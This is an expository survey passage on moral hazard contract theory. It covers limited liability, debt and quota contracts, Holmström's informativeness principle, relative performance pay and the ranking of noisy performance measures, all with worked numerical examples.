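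*Moral hazard with bounded payments* (Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels, 2008) showed that when payments have a floor, there is again a cheapest contract for a given effort, and only one. If the floor costs the principal anything, this contract pays the minimum over a range of results and more for better results, like a stock option. When she can also choose which effort to ask for, the floor may hurt her even though the contract she chooses never pays the minimum.

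### The rent of an agent who cannot be charged

Now suppose the agent is risk-neutral. Without a floor on payments, hidden effort would cost the principal nothing, because she could sell him the project. With a floor, she may have to pay him more than the minimum he would accept for the job.

The simplest case has two levels of effort and two results. Hard work costs the agent c and succeeds with probability p_H. Shirking costs him nothing and succeeds with the lower probability p_L. The principal pays nothing for failure and a bonus b for success. The agent works if

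p_H b − c ≥ p_L b,

so the smallest bonus that works is

b = c/(p_H − p_L).

After his cost, the agent is left with

p_H b − c = c p_L/(p_H − p_L).

This rent equals p_L b, his expected bonus if he shirked. If the principal could charge him, she would subtract the rent from his pay whether he succeeded or failed. His incentive to work would be the same, and he would just break even.

Suppose hard work costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The smallest bonus that induces hard work is 2.5, which leaves the agent a rent of 1. Hard work is efficient if success is worth at least 2.5 to the principal, because it raises the chance of success by 0.4. But she has to pay 2 on average to get it, so she wants it only if success is worth at least 5. If success is worth between 2.5 and 5, she pays nothing and lets the agent shirk, although hard work would increase the total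 surplus.

With more than two possible signals, she has to decide which ones to reward. Suppose she promises a payment t for a signal that occurs with probability q_H after hard work and q_L after shirking. This costs her q_H t on average and adds (q_H − q_L)t to the agent's incentive. Each unit of expected pay therefore buys

1 − q_L/q_H

units of incentive. The signal with the highest likelihood ratio, q_H/q_L, gives the most incentive for the money. Since a risk-neutral agent does not mind having all his pay depend on one signal, she should pay for that signal and nothing else. The agent's rent is c/(ℓ − 1), where ℓ is the highest likelihood ratio. The rent is small if some signal is strong evidence of hard work, and it disappears if some signal is impossible without it.

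*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar change in a model where the principal watches a system evolve and uses a statistical test to choose between two payments. Without a floor, she generally fines the agent when the system's path suggests low effort, and both the incentive and participation constraints bind. If she cannot fine him, only the incentive constraint binds.

### The running example with a floor

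To get hard work in the running example, the principal has to keep the agent from choosing ordinary effort, which costs him 1 less. Hard work multiplies the chance of a 7 by 5/3 and the chance of a 1 by 1/3, so she should pay only for a 7. Since hard work adds 1/3 to the chance of a 7, the payment has to be 3 to cover the agent's extra cost of 1.

The agent's expected pay from hard work is ⅚·3 = 2.5, which leaves him 0.5 after his cost of 2. Ordinary effort would bring him 1.5 and also leave him 0.5, and idling would leave him nothing. Ties are usually assumed to break in the principal's favor, so he works hard. The principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. She could get ordinary effort by paying 1 whenever the result is 1 or 7, but then she would keep only 3. Dütting and colleagues give the same solution. With more actions, finding the cheapest payments generally requires solving a linear program.

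The contract in the opening section paid 0, 1 and 3, and the agent chose ordinary effort. The best contract is the same except that it pays nothing for a result of 1. Removing that payment makes the agent work harder and raises the principal's profit from 2 to 3.5.

If the principal could charge the agent even 0.5, she would get the first-best. She would charge him 0.5 when the result is 1 and pay him 2.5 when it is 7. His expected pay would be 2, equal to his cost of effort, and she would keep 4.

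The floor therefore costs her 0.5, but the agent gains the same amount, so the total is still 4. Risk aversion, by contrast, lowers the total. With the risk-averse agent of the previous section, getting hard work cost 3.31 on average instead of 3. The extra 0.31 only made up for the risk, so he was no better off. They would have avoided this loss if she could have seen his effort.

A rent reduces total surplus only when the principal accepts less effort to avoid paying it. Suppose the best outcome were worth 5 instead of 7. Hard work would create a surplus of 2.33 and ordinary effort a surplus of 2. But the principal would still have to pay 2.5 for hard work, which would leave her with 1.83, so she would choose ordinary effort and keep 2.

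A better outside option for the agent can make this problem smaller. If he could get 0.5 elsewhere, the contract would not have to change, but what had been a rent would now be just enough to get him to sign.

When the work lasts for some time, early bad luck can also leave the agent with so little to gain that he stops working before the contract ends, even though continuing would be efficient. This happens in *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon*, where the best contract includes a signing bonus.

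### Why the best contract can be debt

If output can take many values and the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, the best results are the strongest evidence of effort, so a principal facing a risk-neutral agent would like to pay only for those results. Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, studied what this means when the agent is an entrepreneur who needs money from an investor and neither side can lose more than the project produces.

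With no other restriction, the entrepreneur gets the whole output if it reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise. This gives him a strong incentive to work, but it also gives both sides a reason to cheat. If the threshold is 5, the investor receives 4.9 when output is 4.9 and nothing when it is 5.1, so she would gain by sabotaging a project that was about to succeed. An entrepreneur with an output of 4.9 could secretly borrow 0.1, report 5 and keep everything.

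Innes considered contracts in which the investor's payoff never falls as output rises. The entrepreneur's pay can then rise by at most 1 for each extra unit of output. If his pay never falls either, its slope must be between 0 and 1 everywhere.

It remains to decide where the slope should be 1. A contract that pays him for an extra unit of output at level x costs the investor money whenever output exceeds x, which happens with probability 1 − F(x, a). It encourages effort to the extent that effort raises this probability, which it does at the rate −Fₐ(x, a). The incentive for each unit of expected pay is therefore

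−Fₐ(x, a)/(1 − F(x, a)).

Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, this ratio rises with x, so the entrepreneur should be rewarded when output is high. He receives any output above some level D and nothing below it. The investor therefore holds debt with a face value of D, receiving all the output up to D and exactly D after that.

The best contract in the running example has this form. It pays the agent 0, 0 and 3 and leaves the principal 0, 1 and 4, as if the agent owned the project and owed the principal 4.

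*The form of incentive contracts* (2012) states the general rule in terms of a "critical ratio", which measures the return to rewarding effort in each state of the world. The best contract is debt if the ratio rises with the state and a capped bonus if it falls, since a falling ratio means that rewards have a higher return at lower levels of output.

Innes's argument requires a risk-neutral entrepreneur, since debt leaves him with all the variation above D. It also suggests that firms should never sell shares, but in practice firms do sell them. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) offers an explanation. If the agent has limited capacity to influence the results, the best contract can combine debt with equity.

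### Quotas and bonuses

Sales staff often receive a fixed bonus for reaching a quota. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025) examines when such a contract is optimal, assuming that both sides are risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative.

He starts with a limit on what any contract can achieve. If the agent's payoff after his costs is U, his expected pay is c(a) + U. Each unit of that pay can buy no more incentive than the highest score of any possible outcome. The principal can therefore get effort a only if

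highest score × (c(a) + U) ≥ c′(a).

Jiang finds the effort and payoff that would be best for the principal within this limit, then checks whether some quota and bonus can produce them. The agent must lose at least as much in expected bonus as he saves in effort cost if he switches to any other level of effort. If a quota meets this condition, no other contract is better for the principal.

In one of his examples, output equals effort, a, plus exponentially distributed noise with an average of 1. Effort costs the agent a²/2, and he could get 1 elsewhere. The best contract pays a bonus of 3/2 if output is at least 1. The agent chooses effort of 1, which guarantees the bonus, and the principal keeps 0.5 on average, as much as if she could see the agent's effort. Under the best linear contract, the agent receives about 73 percent of output and chooses effort of about 0.73, which leaves the principal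 0.46 on average.

The quota works like the penalty in Holmström's uniform example, except that a shirker risks losing his bonus instead of paying a fine. Losing the bonus is enough to deter him because his outside option is good, so the principal already has to pay him well and can make all of his pay depend on the quota. By Jiang's inequality, she could still get the first-best effort without leaving him a rent if his outside option were worth as little as 0.5.

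The first-order approach misses this contract. Below the quota, the agent gains more from a higher chance of a bonus than he loses from the extra effort. Once effort reaches 1, the bonus is certain and any further effort is wasted. His payoff therefore has a sharp peak at 1 instead of a flat top, and the first-order approach would lead the principal to prefer the linear contract. Paul Oyer's 2000 analysis of sales quotas used the first-order approach in this kind of setting. Earlier work had shown quotas to be best in some cases with a fixed set of possible outcomes, and Jiang's conditions cover those cases too.

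A quota can be the best contract and still fall short of the first-best. In another of his examples, output is at least a and averages 2a, but very high results are more common than with exponential noise. Effort costs a³, and the agent's outside option is worth nothing. The principal sets a quota of 2/3 and a bonus of 4/9. The agent chooses effort of 2/3, compared with 0.82 in the first-best, and the principal's profit is 0.89 instead of 1.09. About 0.15 of the difference goes to the agent as rent. The other 0.05 is lost surplus, because the principal asks for less effort in order to keep the agent's rent down.

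## Which additional signals are worth paying on

A principal usually sees more than the outcome. A shop owner knows the day's takings, but also the weather, the supervisor's opinion of the sales assistant and how busy the shop across the road was. She could make the assistant's pay depend on any of these. In 1979, Holmström worked out which signals like these would improve the contract, and Steven Shavell independently proved part of the same result.

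### The informativeness principle

Let x be the outcome and y a further signal that both sides observe. Holmström's pay formula keeps its form, but the score now comes from the joint density of x and y: fₐ(x, y; a)/f(x, y; a). Pay should therefore depend on y only if the score does. The score does not depend on y when the joint density splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a),

with effort appearing only in the factor that leaves y out. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to a removes g and leaves hₐ/h, which depends on x alone.

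Statisticians call x a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y) with respect to the agent's effort a if, once x is known, the probability of each value of y is the same whatever the agent did. In that case y adds nothing to an estimate of his effort. A coin toss is one example of such a y. Another is a careless copy of the shop's accounts, if the owner has the originals and the copying errors have nothing to do with the assistant's effort.

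Under the informativeness principle, y has value if and only if the density does not split in this way. Value here means that some contract using both x and y makes the principal and the agent strictly better off than the best contract on x alone. Holmström assumed that the agent is risk-averse, that y costs nothing to collect and that the first-order approach is valid.

One half of the proof shows that an uninformative signal is useless. If a contract makes pay depend on such a signal, y, the principal can replace the varying payments at each outcome x with a single payment that gives the agent the same average utility. The agent's effort does not affect the chances of y given x, so his expected utility stays the same at every level of effort, and he makes the same choice. The single payment costs the principal less on average because the agent dislikes risk. For instance, if the agent's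 utility from pay is 2√t, a coin toss between 0 and 4 gives him the same average utility as a certain payment of 1. The coin toss costs the principal 2 on average, so the certain payment saves 1.

The other half shows that any informative signal helps. If, after some outcome, certain values of y are better evidence of effort than the rest, the principal can add a small bet to the best contract on x alone. She pays slightly more than before if y takes one of the favourable values and slightly less if it does not, with the stakes set so that an agent who makes the intended effort gets the same on average. The bet strengthens his incentive in proportion to the stake. The cost of the risk is proportional to the square of the stake, because his pay did not vary with y before and people are almost indifferent to very small risks. Halving the stake therefore halves the benefit but quarters the cost,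 so the benefit is larger if the stake is small enough.

Even a very noisy signal should therefore have some effect on pay, though a small one. Holmström concluded that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides, and that the principal can gain from a crude pass-or-fail summary of y.

A signal about something other than the agent can also be worth paying on. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, the size of the harvest is no longer evidence of how hard the farm workers tried. The contract should then divide the loss between the landowner and the workers as it would if the landowner had seen how hard they worked.

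Holmström pointed out some limits to the principle. If the principal considers only contracts of a particular form, such as linear ones, an informative signal may not improve them. If the agent learns something about the task before choosing his effort, uninformative signals are still useless, but an informative one can also fail to help, though only by an unlikely coincidence.

### How much a signal is worth

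The informativeness principle does not give the value of a signal, which the principal needs to know if the signal costs anything to collect. She would never pay more than the value of seeing the action itself, which can be very little because Mirrlees's penalties can bring her close to the first-best without further information. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) notes that the benefits of a more precise signal are hard to quantify and so hard to compare with its cost. The principle also does not rank two measures when neither contains the other, as *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) points out.

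For Holmström's repairman, though, the value is easy to calculate. His utility is 2√t − a², and his pay is (λ + μ · score)². The variance of the score is called the Fisher information, I. It measures how precisely a statistician could estimate effort from the signals, since no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1/I. The score averages zero, so expected pay is λ² + μ²I. The incentive condition is 2μI = 2a, so μ = a/I and

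expected pay = λ² + a²/I.

The first term is the flat wage that would give him the same utility. The second is the premium for bearing risk, which halves if the information about his effort doubles.

Holmström extended the example by adding a part that the repairman does not control. This part fails at rate 1/k, so it lasts k on average, and the machine stops when either part fails. The table gives the premium when λ and a are both 1/2 and k is 1. The flat wage is 0.25 throughout.

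| What can fail and what the principal sees | Fisher information | Premium over flat pay |
|---|---|---|
| Only his part can fail; she sees the running time | 1/a² | 0.0625 |
| Either part can fail; she sees the running time and the cause | k/(a²(a + k)) | 0.094 |
| Either part can fail; she sees only the running time | k²/(a²(a + k)²) | 0.141 |

Knowing why a machine failed saves the principal about 0.047 per machine, a third of the premium, so an inspection that costs more is not worth buying, even though its signal is informative. Outside failures still cost her something when she knows the cause, because they end the test of the repairman's work early.

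Without an inspection, she doesn't know which part failed, and the best contract pays him (1/8 + 9x/8)² for a running time of x. With an inspection, the best contract pays him (1/8 + 3x/4)² if his part failed and (1/2 + 3x/4)² if the other part failed. For a machine that lasts the average time of 1/3, he gets 0.25 without an inspection. With one, he gets 0.14 if his part failed and 0.56 if the other part did.

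If the outside part fails at once, there is no evidence about his work, and he receives the flat wage. If it fails later, his pay is higher the longer the machine has run, because his own part was working all that time. The contracts with and without an inspection give him the same expected utility at every level of effort, so his incentives are the same. The inspection lowers the cost of his pay by removing risk.

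### Relative performance pay

Another agent's results can be informative in the same way as the cause of a breakdown. Suppose a salesperson's output is the sum of his effort, a shock to the whole market, and his own luck. A colleague in the same market faces the same shock but has her own luck. His effort doesn't change her sales, but if both had a bad year, the market was probably weak, so his poor result is weaker evidence that he slacked.

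If the shocks are normally distributed and each has a variance of 1, the noise in the agent's output has a variance of 2. When the colleague sells 10 less than expected, the best estimate is that the market caused 5 of the shortfall, so the principal should add 5 to the agent's output before judging it. This lowers the variance of the noise to 1.5. Using the average of ten such colleagues lowers it to about 1.09. It cannot fall below 1, because the colleagues' sales contain no information about the agent's own luck.

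This is the theoretical case for relative performance pay, in which an agent earns more for a given result when others in the same position did badly. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, similarly find that weak industry performance should lower the output at which a manager starts to be paid. Holmström had observed that firms judge managers, at least implicitly, against what was achievable in the economic conditions of the time. Whether firms actually remove the effect of luck from pay is an empirical question.

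In this theory, competition between agents has no value of its own. If the two salespeople worked in unrelated markets, her sales would carry no information about his effort, and a prize for outselling her would only make his pay depend on her luck.

### When pay cannot go any lower or higher

The small bet in Holmström's proof requires the principal to raise pay for some values of y and lower it for others. She can't lower pay that is already at its minimum.

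The running example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a supervisor gives the agent either a good or a bad report. In one version, the report is informative only after a result of 1, when it is good 80 percent of the time if the agent worked hard and 40 percent of the time if he made an ordinary effort. In another version, the same percentages apply after a result of 7, and the report is uninformative after a 1. The table shows what the principal has to pay on average to get hard work.

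| | No report | Report informative after a 1 | Report informative after a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse agent, no floor on pay | 3.31 | 3.11 | 3.23 |
| Risk-neutral agent, pay cannot be negative | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

With the risk-averse agent, both reports help, as the principle predicts. Ordinary effort leaves the principal 2.75. Hard work leaves her 2.89 if the report is informative after a result of 1 and 2.77 if it is informative after a result of 7, so with either report she does better under hard work.

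With the risk-neutral agent and a floor on pay, the report is worthless after a result of 1. The agent already gets nothing then, so a bad report can't reduce his pay. Rewarding a good report would be wasteful, because a 1 with a good report is still weaker evidence of hard work than a 7, unless a good report after a 1 is more than five times as likely under hard work as under ordinary effort. The report is very useful after a 7, because the principal can pay 3 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. This lowers the agent's expected pay to 2, which eliminates his rent and leaves the principal with the first-best profit of 4.

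Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, prove the general result for a risk-neutral agent with two levels of effort. Since the principal pays only for the strongest evidence of effort, a signal has value only if it changes the strength of that evidence. They also give an example with a risk-averse agent whose utility is √w − e, where w is his pay and e is 1 if he works and 0 if he shirks. Output is high half the time if he works and never if he shirks. The best contract pays 4 for high output and nothing for low output. This contract remains the best even if the principal can also observe any of a range of signals that help distinguish bad luck from shirking when output is low.

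A floor on the agent's pay can also make information more valuable. Without one, the principal would sell the project to a risk-neutral agent and have no use for any signal. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) point out in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* that signals matter in this setting only because of the floor, although the floor also restricts how the principal can use them.

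The same paper adds a ceiling on pay, which could come from the principal's limited wealth or from regulation, such as the European Union's limit on bankers' bonuses. The best contract with a risk-neutral agent then pays the minimum below a threshold level of output and the maximum above it. A signal can only change the contract by moving the threshold, so it has value only if it is informative about effort when output is at the threshold, however informative it is at other levels.

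Innes's debt contract, which pays the manager only the output above a face value D, is similar. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026), in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*, show that the contract is still debt when the investor has other signals, although D may depend on them. D should depend on a signal only if the signal changes how strongly the event "output is at least D" indicates effort. Their example is Enron, where investors noticed the misleading accounts only when the company was already going bankrupt and its managers were going to lose their jobs anyway.

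Their condition can even rule out adjusting pay for market conditions. Suppose a manager's effort affects whether a blockbuster drug passes its clinical trial, and in any market the firm earns more than D if the drug passes and less than D if it fails. Market conditions then affect how much the firm earns but not whether it earns more than D, so the contract should ignore them. With an everyday drug, whose sales might exceed D only in a good market, D should depend on the market.

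A signal can justify higher pay even if it suggests poor management, or lower pay even if it suggests good management. A low credit rating may suggest poor management, but it also makes it harder for a firm to raise money and produce high output. If output is high anyway, the manager may deserve more than he would with a good rating. Similarly, a successful new product may suggest good management but make high output less impressive. If the second effect is stronger, the investor would like to raise D after a success. The manager would then conceal the success if he could, so the contract may have to ignore it.

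### When the agent is tempted by something quite different

Holmström's condition relies on the first-order approach, so it can give the wrong answer when the agent is tempted by a very different action. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) describes a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests him. The hours he spends in the office are evidence about shirking, but they have no value to the principal if the real temptation is the far-fetched project, because he would be in the office for that too. In that case, an audit of where the money went would be more useful.

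The obvious repair is to require that the signal help to distinguish the intended action from every other action. They call such a signal globally informative. Surprisingly, even that is not always enough. In their counterexample, the agent can work, at a cost of 1, or shirk in either of two ways at no cost. Output is high or low, and a signal is 0 or 1. The probabilities are:

| | High output, signal 0 | High output, signal 1 | Low output, signal 0 | Low output, signal 1 |
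|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shirk one way | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Shirk the other way | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 |

High output with a signal of 1 is evidence against only one kind of shirking, and high output with a signal of 0 is evidence against only the other. If the principal pays more for a 1 and less for a 0, she makes one kind of shirking less attractive and the other more attractive by the same amount. She has to deter both, so tying pay to the signal only adds risk, and the best contract ignores the signal.

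The example works because the two temptations are exactly balanced. If one were slightly harder to deter, the principal could gain by using the signal to deter it. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that, whenever hidden effort makes the principal worse off, a globally informative signal has value in all but a measure-zero set of cases, so a case picked at random would almost never be an exception. They also show that no weaker condition guarantees this without further assumptions about the agent's preferences. A signal that fails to distinguish the intended action from even one alternative is worthless if that alternative is the one that tempts the agent.

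The other half of the principle, that a signal uninformative about every action has no value, holds whether or not the first-order approach is valid.

### If the agent can shape every result

Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021), in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, object to a more basic assumption in Holmström's model, that the agent chooses a single number and nature determines how it changes the probability of each result. They argue that a chief executive has far more control than that, so they let the agent choose the whole distribution of results.

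Let g be the distribution if the agent suits himself and f the one he chooses. His cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ f ln(f/g) dx, a standard measure of how far f is from g. It is zero if he changes nothing and rises faster and faster as he moves away from g. When he is offered pay of t(x), his best choice is to make f(x) proportional to

g(x) · e^(u(t(x))).

When the agent can target each result separately, a higher payment for one result makes it more likely relative to the others, so the principal should reward the results she wants. In Holmström's model, a reward for one result encourages effort in general, which changes the probabilities of all the results together. The principal might therefore reward a result she doesn't care about because it is evidence of effort.

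With a risk-neutral principal, the best contract satisfies

t + 1/u′(t) = constant + B(x),

where B(x) is the value of the result to her. The score does not appear. The left side increases with t, so pay always rises with the value of the result, and a contract that pays least for middling output, as in Stole's example, is impossible. If the agent is risk-neutral, 1/u′ is constant and he receives B(x) minus a fixed sum, which amounts to buying the project.

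If the contract can depend on x itself, no other signal has any value in this model, however much it reveals about effort. If it can't, B(x) in the formula becomes the expected value of B given the signals the contract can use. A signal is then useful if it helps to estimate what the principal values. For example, a record of the manager's working hours would matter only as far as it helped to predict the firm's true profit.

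Bonham and Riggs-Cragun use this to explain why firms tie executives' pay to totals such as net income. Revenue is often noisier than expenses because demand fluctuates and salaries don't. Other things being equal, the standard theory would then give expenses more weight than revenue in a manager's pay. But shareholders value a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar saved, so in the new model the contract can use revenue minus expenses.

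The two theories differ on which signals to use because they make different assumptions about what the agent can influence. The repairman can make his own part last longer but has no control over the other part, so it is worth finding out which one failed. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's agent can change the probability of every combination of results and signals, though doing so takes effort. That assumption is reasonable for a chief executive's influence over her company's sales and accounts, but not over the price of oil or a competitor's sales.

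## Paying on a noisy measure of the outcome

In all the contracts so far, pay could depend on the outcome itself. *Information and Incentives* (Gjesdal, 1982) studies the case where it cannot. *Information, Risk Sharing and Incentives in Agency Problems* (Xie, 2015) repeats Gjesdal's three main reasons for this restriction. The principal may have to pay the agent before anyone knows the outcome. Measuring the outcome exactly may cost too much, as a perfect audit of every tax return would. Or the only available figure may be an estimate, such as a quality score for a finished project.

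### Two kinds of luck

Let Eⱼₛ be the probability that the measure gives reading s when the true outcome is j. These probabilities form a matrix E with one row for each outcome, and each row sums to 1. An agent who takes action i produces outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ, so the chance of reading s is

Σⱼ qᵢⱼ Eⱼₛ.

In matrix notation, the measure turns the outcome probabilities q into reading probabilities qE. The agent cares only about qE, because his pay depends on the reading, while the principal's income depends only on q.

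Chance in production, such as the weather, is therefore part of q, and measurement errors are part of E. The agent can't tell from his pay which kind of luck he had, but the principal's income differs between the two.

In the running example, suppose a bookkeeper always records a 0 correctly but confuses a 1 with a 7, in either direction, with probability e:

| True outcome | Reading of 0 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 7 |
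|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − e | e |
| 7 | 0 | e | 1 − e |

Hard work now leads to a reading of 7 with probability ⅚(1 − e) + ⅙e = ⅚ − ⅔e. Ordinary effort leads to one with probability ½ for any e, because the errors in the two directions cancel out. Hard work therefore raises the probability of a reading of 7 by (1 − 2e)/3 instead of 1/3.

Take the risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot be negative. As before, the principal should pay only for a reading of 7, and the payment has to make up for the extra cost of 1. If e is below ½, the payment is

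3/(1 − 2e),

and the agent's expected pay is

(⅚ − ⅔e) · 3/(1 − 2e) = (2.5 − 2e)/(1 − 2e).

The principal can still get ordinary effort by paying 1 for a reading of either 1 or 7, which leaves her 3 at any error rate. Her best contract gives these results:

| Error rate | Action | Payment for a reading of 7 | Expected pay | Principal keeps | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard work | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
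| 0.05 | Hard work | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | Hard work | 3.75 | 2.875 | 3.125 | 0.875 |
| 1/8 | Hard work | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Between 1/8 and 1/2 | Ordinary effort | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Up to an error rate of 1/8, bookkeeping errors shift money from the principal to the agent but leave the total at 4. Above 1/8, the principal stops paying for hard work, so the total falls to 3 and the agent loses his whole rent. The agent therefore does best when the error rate is just under 1/8.

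At an error rate of ½, readings of 1 and 7 are equally likely after either kind of effort, and no contract can induce hard work. Above ½ the books become useful again, and the records of a bookkeeper who always swaps the two numbers are as useful as those of one who never does, provided the principal knows about the swapping.

Suppose instead that the books are always accurate but hard work produces a 7 only 77 percent of the time, the same as the chance of a reading of 7 when e is 0.1. The principal would have to offer the same contract, at the same expected cost of 2.875, because the probabilities are the same. But hard work would now bring in only 5.6 on average, leaving her 2.725, so she would settle for ordinary effort. With the careless bookkeeper, hard work still brings in 6 on average, so she prefers it.

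Measurement error would cost the principal nothing if the agent were risk-neutral and she could charge him for low readings. With an error rate of 0.1, she could pay him 2.875 for a reading of 7 and charge him 0.875 for a reading of 1. His expected pay would be 2, the cost of his effort. With the risk-averse agent of the earlier sections, errors are costly even without a floor on pay. To get him to work hard, she must pay a risk premium of 0.31 when the measure is accurate and 0.63 when the error rate is 0.1.

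Noise can also strengthen the incentives in a given contract. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, consider an agent who earns more for higher output only above a threshold. If the threshold is high, he reaches it only with good luck, so less noise can weaken his incentive to work. For example, suppose effort raises average sales from 0 to 1 and the agent gets a bonus if sales reach 3. If sales are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, effort raises his chance of a bonus from 7 to 16 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.5, he has almost no chance of a bonus whether or not he makes the effort.

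### False positives

One of the bookkeeper's two kinds of mistake is much more harmful than the other. Suppose he records a 7 as a 1 with probability e but never the reverse. This reduces the chance of recording a 7 by the same proportion after hard work and after ordinary effort, so the principal can raise the payment to 3/(1 − e) and the expected cost stays at 2.5.

Now suppose he sometimes records a 1 as a 7 but never the reverse. An agent who makes an ordinary effort produces more 1s than one who works hard, so he benefits more from the mistakes. The expected cost of inducing hard work rises to 2.83 at an error rate of 0.1, and the principal stops trying to induce it when the error rate exceeds 1/7. If the agent is risk-neutral and there is a floor on pay, missing a success only makes the bonus less frequent, but recording false successes makes a recorded success weaker evidence of hard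 work.

*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* studies this problem in firms that test new product features on their users. An engineer knows something about the quality of his feature and decides whether to run a test. The firm launches the feature if its measured value is above a threshold. The contract combines a bonus for a launch with a share of the feature's long-run value, but the firm can charge the engineer only a limited amount if the feature turns out to be harmful.

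Noise and the limit on charges cause a problem only when they occur together. Suppose a test costs the engineer 1 and the firm 3, and he gets a quarter of the long-run value of anything launched. Without the limit, he receives a quarter of the total surplus, so he runs a test only if it is worthwhile for him and the firm together. If the test is noiseless and the threshold is not negative, the firm never launches a harmful feature, so the limit has no effect.

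An engineer who gets a share of a feature's value may run tests that waste money if the firm can charge him only a limited amount for losses. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be worth 12 or −12, the test gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time, and the feature is launched only if it passes. The expected value of launches is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, which is less than the test's total cost of 4. With a quarter of all gains and losses, the engineer would expect to earn 0.75, which would not cover his own cost of 1. But if the firm can charge him at most 0.5 for a harmful launch, he expects to earn 1.125 − 0.0625 = 1.0625, so he runs the test.

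The paper finds that a launch bonus can be part of the best contract, although it rewards lucky launches too. The best contract here is the one that guarantees the largest share of the firm's full-information profit, whatever the engineer privately knows. If a feature's commonly known default value is zero, that contract is a launch bonus alone. The engineer's expected bonus rises only with the chance of a launch, so he keeps less of the surplus from tests that are barely worth running.

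### When one measure is always better

A principal choosing between two measures wants to know whether one is better regardless of the agent's costs and preferences. This differs from adding a signal to those she already has, because she gives up one measure to get the other.

The statistician David Blackwell answered a similar question about decisions in the early 1950s. One measure is at least as good as another for every decision if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that one could reproduce it by adding noise to the first reading without looking at the outcome. In matrix notation, this means

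E′ = EG,

where each row of G contains probabilities that sum to 1. For example, if a clerk copies the books of a bookkeeper with an error rate of 5 percent and makes the same kinds of mistake equally often, the copy has an error rate of 9.5 percent.

Grossman and Hart, and also Gjesdal, showed that a garbled measure cannot lower the principal's costs, provided that the agent's utility is the sum of a part that depends on pay and a part that depends on his action. The argument resembles the earlier one against tying pay to a coin toss. If pay depends on the clerk's copy, each reading in the original books gives the agent a lottery over payments. The principal could use the original books instead and replace each lottery with a guaranteed payment that the agent values equally. He would make the same choice, and she would pay no more on average. The guaranteed payment is at least as large as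 the lottery's lowest payment, so it also respects any minimum on pay.

Xie points out that the second measure only needs to have the same probabilities as a copy of the first; it doesn't have to be an actual copy. Suppose two inspectors make independent mistakes and one makes fewer than the other. The careless inspector's report may still contain information that the careful one's lacks, so the principal might want both. If she can have only one, she should choose the careful inspector's.

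Gjesdal also found that Blackwell's ranking can fail if the agent's attitude to risk depends on what he does. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* describes Gjesdal's counterexample, in which the principal has no information but paying the agent at random makes both better off.

Random pay can help the principal. Suppose, for example, that an agent who works values a payment t at t − 1, while one who shirks values it at 2√(1 + t) − 2. He therefore dislikes risk only if he shirks. He will work for a flat wage only if it is at least 3. If the principal instead pays him 8 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, working and shirking both give him a utility of 1, so he is willing to work for an average of 2. A meaningless signal is useful here because tying pay to it makes shirking less attractive. If the principal can run her own lotteries, however, she can add the noise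 herself, and a garbled measure again has no advantage.

### Comparing the strength of the evidence

Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs of measures unranked. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, ranked more of them by comparing the scores of their readings. Kim showed that one measure is better than another if its scores are distributed like the other's with added noise that averages zero (a mean-preserving spread).

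A measure is better when its scores are more spread out, because its readings are then stronger evidence about effort. Adding noise to the measure, or garbling it, reduces this spread and so makes it worse, because a garbled reading's score is an average of the scores of the original readings that could have led to it.

Xie states that, when the first-order approach is valid, a measure is at least as good as another for every risk-neutral principal if and only if it passes this test. The test depends on the first-order approach because the score reflects only small changes in effort. The test also leaves some measures unranked, and *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* finds that it can seldom compare the information from different auditing policies. The paper offers an extension that can often rank them, but the extension requires a further assumption about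 the agent's utility function.

These rankings concern only incentives. A risk-averse principal also wants the agent to share her losses. If the contract can include the outcome, it can share those losses directly, and other signals matter only for incentives. Xie shows that if the contract cannot include the outcome, the principal needs a measure that is informative about both the outcome and the agent's effort. It can then be worth basing pay on a signal even if it contains no information about effort.

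Xie gives the example of a client in a medical malpractice case who pays a lawyer partly by the hour and partly by the result. The example is not conclusive, because the result is also evidence of how well the lawyer worked.

### Three orders

Holmström wrote in 1982 that nobody knew whether Blackwell's condition was necessary in principal-agent problems. Zizhe Xia's *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* answers the question without using scores or the first-order approach.

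Let v be the list of utilities that the agent gets from the payments for each reading. His expected utility from pay after each outcome is then

u = Ev.

If he takes action i, his expected payoff is qᵢ · u − cᵢ. His choice depends on the contract only through u, so two measures that can produce the same u can produce the same behavior. Xia therefore compares the set of u each measure can produce.

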